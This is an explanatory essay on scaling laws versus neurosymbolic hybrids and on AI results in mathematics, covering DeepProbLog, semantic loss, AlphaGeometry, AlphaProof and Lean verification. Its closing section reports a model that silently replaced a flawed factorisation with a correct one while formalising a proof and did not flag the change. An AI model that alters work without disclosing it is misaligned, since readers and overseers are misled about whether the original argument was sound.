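Chinchilla's smaller size makes its predictions slightly worse, but the extra data improves them by more. Overall, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises only from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Yet Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a gain of about seven percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

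In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024) recovered data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper, fitted the same formula again and found a mistake in the original fit. The published constants matched the points poorly, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Halving the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much data with the old constants, but less than 7 times as much with the corrected ones. The new fit kept the general shape of the curve and still supported training smaller models on more text, but extrapolating the old fit over several orders of magnitude would have given badly wrong results.

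A scaling law predicts a model's average error, or loss, on text similar to its training text, but not which abilities the model will have. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a new model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, where the old one gave it 1%. The new model almost always succeeds where the old one almost always failed, but the average loss falls by only about 0.005. A slight improvement at guessing adjectives could lower the loss by the same amount. The scaling law also gives no prediction for problems unlike anything in the training data, because nobody measured the loss on such problems when fitting it.

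The formula also implies that if the amount of training data, D, stays fixed, L cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however many parameters the network has. Deng and Li (2025) make this limit central to their case for hybrids in *How large language models need symbolism*. They argue that scaling works only where data are abundant, and that usable data are scarce at the frontiers of research, where AI would have to discover something new by reasoning. They add that this does not mean scaling has reached its ceiling. Training on problems with checkable answers partly addresses the shortage, because it needs fewer human examples. The 2022 formula covers neither that kind of training nor the computing power a model uses while answering.

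None of this suggests that scaling will end soon. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* attributes the sceptics' case to a "hunch", because there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. A smooth curve for prediction error is good evidence that larger models will predict text better. Forecasting general AI from that curve also requires assuming that the relevant abilities improve along with prediction.

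### What a transformer can compute

Some critics say that neural networks of any size cannot follow rules step by step. Theorists have shown that this is partly true of transformers that have to answer immediately.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions of the text at the same time. This makes training fast on graphics processors, but it limits a calculation in which each step depends on the last to as many stages as there are layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that, if a transformer stores its internal numbers with limited precision, one pass through it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple units, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on, can solve with the same number of layers however long the input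 is. The number of units may grow with the length of the input.

TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but it probably excludes a task that a patient child can do. The child sees five different objects placed under five cups, hears a list of swaps, such as "first and third, second and fifth", and works out where each object ends up. One quick method is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for 32 swaps and six for 64. The number of rounds still grows with the list, whereas a trained transformer has the same number of layers for every input. A deeper model can handle longer lists, but if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length.

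Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. After each swap, the model writes down the current arrangement. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so the model can easily compute it in a single pass. The calculation can then have as many stages as there are lines.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. That includes the cups example, since five objects have only 120 arrangements. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P. An ordinary computer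 can solve these problems in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and they include most of what people use computers for.

Neural networks can follow rules step by step if they have room to write out the steps, which answers the claim that they cannot. This use of written steps also explains why more computing power per answer helps in ways that a larger network alone may not. Defenders of symbols could respond that the written steps are themselves symbols and that the network now serves as the processor of a symbol system, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed in 1988. But this symbol system needs no separate component or hand-written rules, so it gives developers no reason to abandon scaling.

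The proofs establish what a transformer can compute with the right weights, but not whether training will find those weights. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, failed on outputs longer than those in its training, even though the theorems did not rule out success. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) trained small transformers on tasks like the one with the cups, and accuracy rose sharply when the training examples included the intermediate steps. However, the researchers already knew the correct procedure and supplied its steps, whereas a general system would have to find a suitable procedure for an unfamiliar task by itself.

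Reliability is also a problem. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes a thousand steps correctly only about 37% of the time. Developers can have the model check its work, or build a hybrid system that hands the calculation to an ordinary program.

### Whether symbolic knowledge can replace scale

Velasquez and colleagues make a different case for hybrids in *PNAS Nexus*. They argue that networks are wasteful, and largely leave aside what networks can do in principle. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.15 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much.

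Velasquez and colleagues theorize that neural networks learn easily where the patterns in the data are smooth and badly where they change abruptly. Developers deal with abrupt regions by adding data and parameters. The researchers propose that a system should instead translate its internal state into symbols when it reaches such a region, reason through it by rule, and translate the result back. A small network would then be enough for the smooth parts. They ran no new experiments, and their support for the broader case comes from other groups' systems, none of which demonstrates the full cycle.

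The best of their examples is PhysORD, which predicts how a vehicle will move off-road. Its designers built conservation laws into the system and used a neural network to estimate quantities that the laws do not supply. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters, and with more training it did 46% better. Velasquez and colleagues later describe the models it beat as a hundred times larger, but 96.9% fewer parameters makes them about 32 times larger. Another system, which recognises new kinds of object from a few examples, used symbolic knowledge to beat the best purely neural competitor by 2% with a model about 95% smaller.

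Their examples from language are less convincing. One group extracted common-sense knowledge from GPT-3 and used it to train a model a hundredth of the size, which then did better than GPT-3 on common-sense reasoning. The second example, Ctrl-G, combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter statistical model that keeps its text within logical constraints. Human judges rated it over 30% better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at writing good text that obeyed the constraints. But Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge that both methods distil knowledge from an already trained language model. They hope that hybrids will one day make the large model unnecessary, but neither example shows that.

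The demonstrated savings are real but confined to narrow tasks, and the most dramatic one comes from a field where physicists have already written down the rules. Nobody has such equations for common sense, as Cyc's long history illustrates. The comparison with the brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but it does not favour symbols in particular. Sutton's Oak Lab is aiming for the same 20 watts without any hand-made rules. Velasquez and colleagues call hybrids an "antithesis" to scaling laws in their title, but they end by describing the two as complementary.

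Their examples also don't test Sutton's main claim, which is that the advantage of built-in knowledge disappears as computing power grows. He never denied that such knowledge helps at first. To test his claim, researchers would have to train hybrids and plain networks at many sizes and compare how their performance improves. If the hybrid needed a hundredth of the data at every size, building in symbols would be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in data, and could bring general AI considerably closer. If the plain network caught up as both grew, the hybrid would only have reached sooner a level that scaling would reach anyway.

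## Experiments with networks trained through logical rules

Researchers have already tested Sutton's claim in a limited way by comparing hybrids with plain networks as the number of training examples grows, mostly on small, artificial tasks.

The standard task is adding two handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) used it in *DeepProbLog* to test a programming language of the same name. The programmer writes logical rules, and neural networks supply the probabilities of some of the facts the rules use.

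### Learning digits from their sums

Each training example consists of two images of digits, labeled only with the sum of the two digits. A network takes each image as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The programmer supplies a single rule: the sum of two images is s if the first shows digit a, the second shows digit b, and a + b = s.

Write p₁(a) for the probability that the network gives to digit a in the first image, and p₂(b) for digit b in the second. Then:

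P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the label is 1. In an example from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer paper on the same system, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. For the second image the figures are 0.2 and 0.6. Only two pairs add up to 1:

- 0 and then 1: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
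- 1 and then 0: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

So P(sum = 1) is 0.50. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.69, and it would be zero if the network gave the correct sum a probability of 1.

Training then has to work out how each digit probability affects the loss. A small increase in p₁(0) raises P(sum = 1) by 0.6 times as much, because a 0 in the first image gives the right sum only if the second image is a 1. The same increase in p₁(1) raises it by only 0.2 times as much. An increase in p₁(7) does nothing, since no digit added to 7 makes 1. Backpropagation continues from there into the network:

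effect of a weight on the loss = effect of P on the loss × Σ (effect of each digit probability on P × effect of the weight on that digit probability)

The pair "0 and then 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50 probability that the sum is 1, or 96%, and the other pair accounts for 4%. The digit classifier therefore receives the same error signal as if someone had labelled the first image "96% a 0, 4% a 1". In this way, the rule converts one label for the sum into a graded label for each digit.

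At the start of training, the network's probabilities are close to arbitrary, and most sums fit several pairs of digits. But only two zeros add up to 0, and only two nines add up to 18. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that add up to 1, and so on through the digits.

### Data efficiency

The 2019 paper compared DeepProbLog with a plain convolutional network that took both images as input and chose directly among the possible sums. The researchers tested the two systems on single digits and on two-digit numbers, with one image per digit. The percentages are the share of sums each system got right on new images.

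| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |

On single digits, the plain network makes between 2.3 and 2.8 times as many mistakes as DeepProbLog at every training-set size, even though the accuracy gap shrinks from 44 percentage points to 4. The shrinking gap looks like the pattern Sutton describes, but the rule's advantage had not disappeared by the largest size tested. The plain network needs 30,000 examples to do slightly better than DeepProbLog does with 3,000, so in this experiment the rule helped about as much as ten times the data. The figure for 300 examples is unreliable because DeepProbLog's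 accuracy varied by about 25 points either way between runs.

DeepProbLog's advantage is much larger with two-digit numbers. The plain network must distinguish 199 possible sums with few examples of each, while DeepProbLog still only has to learn to recognize ten digits.

The rule also reduced the harm from wrong labels. When the researchers replaced 60% of the training sums with random numbers, the plain network's accuracy on single digits fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog reached 92.9%. Random sums don't push the digit classifier in any consistent direction, so the correct 40% have more influence on what it learns.

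The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain network, which had to learn addition from examples, whereas DeepProbLog was given it at the start. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct rule helps a system that doesn't already have it. A language model that has already learned to add from text would gain less. The researchers also didn't vary the size of the network, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when computing power grows.

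### Longer inputs

DeepProbLog's digit classifier, trained only on single digits, also added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy. Manhaeve and colleagues had already tested the 2018 version on three-digit numbers, which their plain network could not process because it accepted only inputs of a fixed length.

The symbolic component adds exactly at any length, but it does not correct the network's errors in reading the digits. An accuracy of 97.2% on single-digit sums corresponds to about 98.6% for each image. If errors are independent, the system would add two 50-digit numbers correctly only about a quarter of the time.

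Sorting gave cleaner results because the inputs were numbers rather than images, which a network can misread. The researchers wrote the sorting procedure except for the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, which a network learned from examples of whole lists before and after sorting. After training on lists of at most six numbers, the system correctly sorted every test list of 64 numbers. An earlier hybrid, differentiable Forth, correctly sorted 20.7% of those lists after training on lists of four.

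These results are a long way from general reasoning. In the sorting experiment, the programmer wrote the loop that made sorting work at any length, and the network learned only to compare two numbers. The experiments show that a network can learn a missing piece of a known procedure from very little data. General AI would also have to find the procedure, often in situations that nobody has described in symbols. Delvecchio and colleagues also consider synthetic tasks designed around a new method unsuitable for comparing systems.

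### Penalties for breaking a rule

DeepProbLog keeps the rule as a running program. A simpler approach adds a penalty to the loss and leaves the network as it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the penalty as:

semantic loss = −log Σ (probability of each combination of outputs that obeys the rule)

total loss = ordinary loss + w × semantic loss, where w sets how much the rule counts

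Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "red" and 0.3 to "green" for an image of a traffic light, and the rule is that exactly one of them is lit. Red alone has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and green alone has 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the rule is satisfied with probability 0.66. The semantic loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the network's probabilities moved to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss would fall to about 0.02. The calculation doesn't use the light's true colour, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images.

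Xu and colleagues tested this on Fashion, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories, with the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one category. With 100 labelled pictures and the rest unlabelled, the semantic loss penalty raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. With every picture labelled, it made no difference (89.9% without and 89.8% with). This fits Sutton's pattern better than the digit sums do, because the network already learns from fully labelled data that each picture has one category. Even with few labels, little of the gain depends on logic. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, accuracy was 78.5% with neither penalty, 96.3% with a standard penalty for unconfident predictions, and 98.4% with the semantic loss.

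The rule made more difference when it was not obvious from the data. In one task, a small network trained on about 960 examples had to mark the shortest route across a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of its answers that were connected routes between the right points from 7.0% to 69.9%. The share of entirely correct answers rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, although the network got slightly fewer individual connections right.

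### Degrees of truth

A logic tensor network instead puts rules into the loss by means of degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), arithmetic replaces the logical connectives:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: a × b
- a or b: a + b − a × b
- if a then b: 1 − a + a × b

For the traffic light above, "if red, then not green" has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. A rule about all traffic lights combines the values a₁, a₂ and so on for the individual lights:

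for all: 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

The programmer chooses p. If three lights have the values 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, their combined value is 0.89 (the ordinary average) when p is 1 and 0.84 when p is 2. Larger values of p bring the combined value closer to 0.73, so the worst violation counts for more. Training adjusts the weights to make the combined truth of all the rules as high as possible.

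With degrees of truth, a program can use general statements that have exceptions, such as "friends of smokers normally smoke", without adding up every possible combination of facts. But statements that mean the same thing can get different values. If "red" has the value 0.9, "red and red" has the value 0.81. Two wordings of one rule can therefore train a network differently. The semantic loss avoids this because it depends only on which combinations obey the rule. Xu and colleagues applied another method based on degrees of truth to their ten-category rule. One wording gave a constant value of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so the network had almost nothing to learn from.

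### Whether the rule still holds after training

Of the three methods, only DeepProbLog enforces its rule after training. It applies the addition rule each time it answers, so every answer is the sum of two digits. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks apply their rules only during training. With the semantic loss, 30% of the routes across the grid were still invalid afterwards. A user of a Logic Tensor Network can calculate how true a rule is for new data, but a low value does not block the output.

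Developers can make an ordinary network obey a rule by adding a final layer that gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a layer in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. In the traffic light example, "both" and "neither" get a probability of zero, and red alone rises from 0.63 to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95. The layer guarantees that the outputs obey the rule, but the light may not actually be red.

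### The cost of exact inference

To find the probability of an answer, DeepProbLog has to account for every combination of facts that would make it true. The ProbLog language on which it builds has a standard example. A burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she is in a position to hear it (0.5). She calls in three cases:

- earthquake only: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09
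- burglary only: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04
- both: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

The total is 0.14. Logicians use the word "model" for a combination that makes a formula true, so this procedure is called weighted model counting. The number of combinations grows from eight for three facts to more than a billion for thirty.

Weighted model counting is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each solution can be checked quickly. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in that class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any, which is very hard for some formulas.

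DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. In the alarm example, 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) also gives 0.14, without listing the cases. The system can reuse a circuit when the probabilities change, so single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each sum. Compilation took about 0.01 seconds per example for single-digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game, the largest program in the 2019 paper. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the formula.

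Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, review several ways to avoid the full calculation:

- **Sampling.** The system examines a random selection of combinations and weights them to estimate the total.
- **Bounds.** The system stops early and reports a range. If it has checked only the cases with an earthquake and those in which Mary cannot hear, it can already conclude that the probability of a call lies between 0.10 and 0.50.
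- **A learned substitute.** A second network trains on solved examples and then predicts the result of the count.
- **Local calculations.** Training considers how each variable fits its neighbours and never computes the total over all combinations. Researchers have used this for protein design, with several thousand interacting amino acids in a single example.

Each method gives up some accuracy, certainty or completeness. Marra and colleagues accept that exact inference can be intractable but reject the conclusion that hybrids cannot scale. They are right that the difficulty often lies in the problem itself. A plain network does not solve it either; it uses a fixed amount of computation to produce an answer that may be wrong. That predictability is still a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate in advance how much computation a larger network will need, whereas a slightly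 more complicated rule can make exact training infeasible.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reasons. In a harder version of the addition task, each example has three images, and the only training information is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network soon learned to label every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 always satisfies the rule. The researchers then added a penalty for using too few different digits. With a low weight on this penalty, the network still labeled every image 0. With a medium weight it sometimes learned the digits, and with a high weight it always did.

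Such solutions are called reasoning shortcuts. They arise when the rules and the training data do not determine what the symbols mean. The original task can also have them if the training pairs are badly chosen. Suppose every pair contains one even and one odd digit. A network could read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It would read 4 and 7 as 5 and 6, and the sum would still be 11. The sum would be wrong only if both digits were even or both were odd, as with 4 and 2, which the network would read as 5 and 3.

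In the 2019 paper, researchers measured how often this happens in a task with two coins. Each image showed both coins, and the label said only whether they had landed on the same side. Over 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 learned the intended meanings and 33 learned other meanings that fitted the labels equally well, such as heads and tails reversed. When the researchers labelled one of the coins in just 10 images, 92 runs learned the intended meanings. A little direct supervision was enough here, but the task had only two symbols.

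*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car's network may learn to output "red light" whenever it sees either, and the car will still stop every time it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the way, the network labels a pedestrian as a red light and the vehicle drives on.

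The problem does not show up in training accuracy, and it may not show up in tests on similar data either. The shortcut also undermines the usual reasons for choosing a hybrid. The system's explanation, that it stopped for a red light, is false. A formal proof that the system always stops for pedestrians would cover only what the network labels as a pedestrian.

Labelling the intermediate symbols is the most direct remedy, but it reduces the saving in data. Developers can also train the network on several tasks at once. If the car's training had included the emergency rule, confusing pedestrians with red lights would have produced errors. Marconato and colleagues consider preventing shortcuts effectively without much extra labelling an open problem. Marra and colleagues mention the possibility of taking the symbols' meanings from a large pretrained model of language and images. The hybrid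 may then inherit that model's errors, and it would rely on scaling for the meanings, which logic cannot supply.

### LeCun's objection and non-differentiable solvers

Yann LeCun's view that symbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way networks learn reflects a real difficulty. Gradient descent depends on how a small change in a weight affects the loss, but the output of a logical rule often stays the same when its inputs change slightly. Suppose a program takes the most probable digit for each image and adds the two. In the example above, it reads 0 and 1 and returns 1. If p₁(0) rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the program still returns 1, so its output doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

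Marra and colleagues list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that it responds smoothly to small changes, among the misconceptions about the field. Training needs a gradient for the network's weights, and there are several ways to get one without differentiating the solver:

- **Use the probability of the answer.** When p₁(0) rises from 0.80 to 0.81, P(sum = 1) rises from 0.500 to 0.506. The addition rule is all-or-nothing, but this probability changes smoothly.
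- **Use the solver to produce labels.** Any program that can work out the 96% and 4% from the digit example can hand them to the network as training targets. With exact figures, this gives the same gradient as DeepProbLog.
- **Correct the network's guesses.** A logic program finds digits that are consistent with the sum, and the network trains on those.
- **Compare several runs.** The system calls the solver on slightly altered inputs and estimates a direction for learning from the differences between its answers.

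Marra and colleagues clearly win this argument if "incompatible" means that gradient descent cannot train a network together with a symbolic program. DeepProbLog had already done this in 2018. Language models now also learn from exact checkers without gradients passing through them, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does with a proof checker. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because approximate solvers change the training signal and repeated calls to a solver can be slow. In most of these experiments, people also wrote the rules, while gradient descent trained the network.

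### Where the rules come from

Hand-written rules were the bottleneck for Cyc, and they would limit these hybrids in the same way. A program can instead extract rules from a trained network. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes a repeated cycle of training a network, extracting rules and reasoning with them. He argues that this could lead towards general AI, because a rule learned from a limited number of cases applies to all others. If a network learns from towers of blocks that A is taller than C whenever A is taller than B and B is taller than C, the same rule works for comparing numbers.

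That holds only if the extracted rule is correct. Marcus's network, trained on even binary numbers, would have yielded the false rule that the last digit is always 0. D'Avila Garcez himself calls extraction the main bottleneck and says that for large language models it is "a daunting task, if not impossible".

Bortolotti and colleagues tried a more practical source of rules by asking language models to translate task descriptions into logical formulas, which the researchers then built into hybrids. The better models often wrote formulas close to those of human experts, particularly when the description was detailed. However, the researchers had given the models a complete list of symbols and their meanings, so the models did not have to decide which symbols the task needed. Also, if a formula wrongly excludes a correct answer, a layer that enforces it can never give that answer. But if language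 models become reliable at this work, larger models would also produce better hybrids, and progress in neurosymbolic methods would no longer be easy to separate from progress in scaling.

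## Hybrid systems in mathematics and algorithm discovery

Mathematics suits hybrids unusually well because its rules already exist, so nobody has to extract them from a network or invent them for each task. A program that applies these rules correctly never draws a false conclusion from true premises. Google DeepMind built the best-known mathematical hybrids in 2024 and 2025. General language models soon matched them on olympiad problems, and in 2026 began to prove statements that had been open for decades.

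### AlphaGeometry and its rivals

AlphaGeometry works on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Its deduction engine applies a list of geometric rules to the facts of a problem. Hard proofs often need a new point or line in the figure, which the engine cannot add, so a language model proposes one.

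Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. In simplified form, one cycle goes like this:

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC. It has only one triangle and nothing to compare it with, so it stops short of the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes. BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC is given, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Triangles with three equal sides have equal angles, so the angles at B and C are equal.

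The first new point is rarely enough for harder problems. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the cycle then repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion.

Few olympiad proofs exist in a form a program can read, so the developers generated their own. They drew random figures, used the engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the steps it depended on. When a proof used a point that the fact itself did not involve, that point became a training example of a useful construction.

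Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), who built the system, tested it on 30 olympiad problems in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They also tested its parts separately:

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (geometric rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
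| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 26. Its engine alone solved 14, and the trained model added the other 11. When hand-written rules of thumb replaced the model, the system solved four of those 11. With suggestions from GPT-4, which is far larger than AlphaGeometry's model, it solved only one of them, so training on the engine's proofs mattered more here than size.

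Later solvers did not use a neural network. In a 2024 paper, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues combined Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, with other classical methods. Their system solved 21 of the same 30 problems on a laptop. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which solved 28. HAGeo runs an engine like AlphaGeometry's and, if that fails, tries many sets of extra points chosen by fixed rules of thumb. The 30 problems had already been public for some time, so its designers could have tuned their rules to them. Even so, a neural network was evidently not essential for this kind of problem.

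DeepMind improved both halves of AlphaGeometry, giving the second version a stronger language model and a faster symbolic engine, along with a richer formal language. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the new version solved 84% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), the formal language can express roughly 88% of the same problems, so most of those the system failed to solve were ones it could not express.

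### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, uses Lean, a programming language in which people can state and prove almost any theorem. After each step of a proof, Lean works out what remains to be shown, and it rejects any step that does not apply. For example, in a proof that n² is even whenever n is even, writing n as 2k changes the goal to showing that (2k)² is even, and rewriting (2k)² as 2 × 2k² completes the proof.

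A neural network suggests possible steps and estimates how promising each resulting goal is. A search program then explores the most promising branches, much as AlphaGo explored moves.

Few people write proofs in Lean, so the team again had to create its own training material. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one. Whenever Lean accepted an attempt, training made the network more likely to use the steps in it, and the improved network could then handle harder statements. Mistranslations did little damage, because Lean could still check proofs of the altered problems.

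For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before returning to the original. At the 2024 olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs the program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs from a pool of earlier versions into a prompt, and Gemini proposes edits. The evaluator scores the edited program, and good versions are added to the pool. Gemini's weights stay fixed, so the improvements accumulate in the programs.

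The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers). The textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out the formulas. When the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Others had already found methods with smaller exponents, but none were practical.

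### Two olympiads

In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind each tested a general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Asher (2025) noted on a forum for Lean users that OpenAI's model had no tools, code, internet access or Lean, and took about as long as the students. The amount of computing power it used was not public.

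So a model can write olympiad-level proofs without a separate symbolic component while it runs. The comparison cannot show that prose works better than Lean, because the general models were a year newer and faced different problems. Their developers also did not fully disclose how they trained them, so the models may have learned from proofs that Lean had checked, even if they never called Lean during the contest.

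Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its Aristotle system also solved five of the six 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean, which helps to separate the effect of the proof format from that of the year. Marcus, who counts systems like AlphaProof as a vindication of hybrids, can fairly say that the formal approach had kept pace. But if both approaches solved five of the six problems, the results are no evidence that either is necessary. To measure what the checker contributes, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice with equal computing power, once with Lean and once without.

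### From test problems to open problems

Contest problems and most benchmark problems have known solutions. FrontierMath Tier 4, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in July 2025, consists of research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Because the test checks only final answers, it can miss a flawed argument that happens to reach the right one.

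OpenAI turned to open problems after exhausting its existing tests. It published its largest batch of results on 6 October 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. If each family answers one of the problems, the model succeeded on at most about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product.

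Reporting the number of attempts was an improvement on an earlier release. When OpenAI announced ten results that August at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean catches sign errors like this one. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

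A minority of the results came with formal proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives 42% of the main results. The figures may differ because the articles count different things, or because OpenAI added formalisations later. Readers depend on human experts to check the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

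### What Lean has certified since

Lean's verdict applies to the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a polynomial:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked for a version in Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted its proof. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

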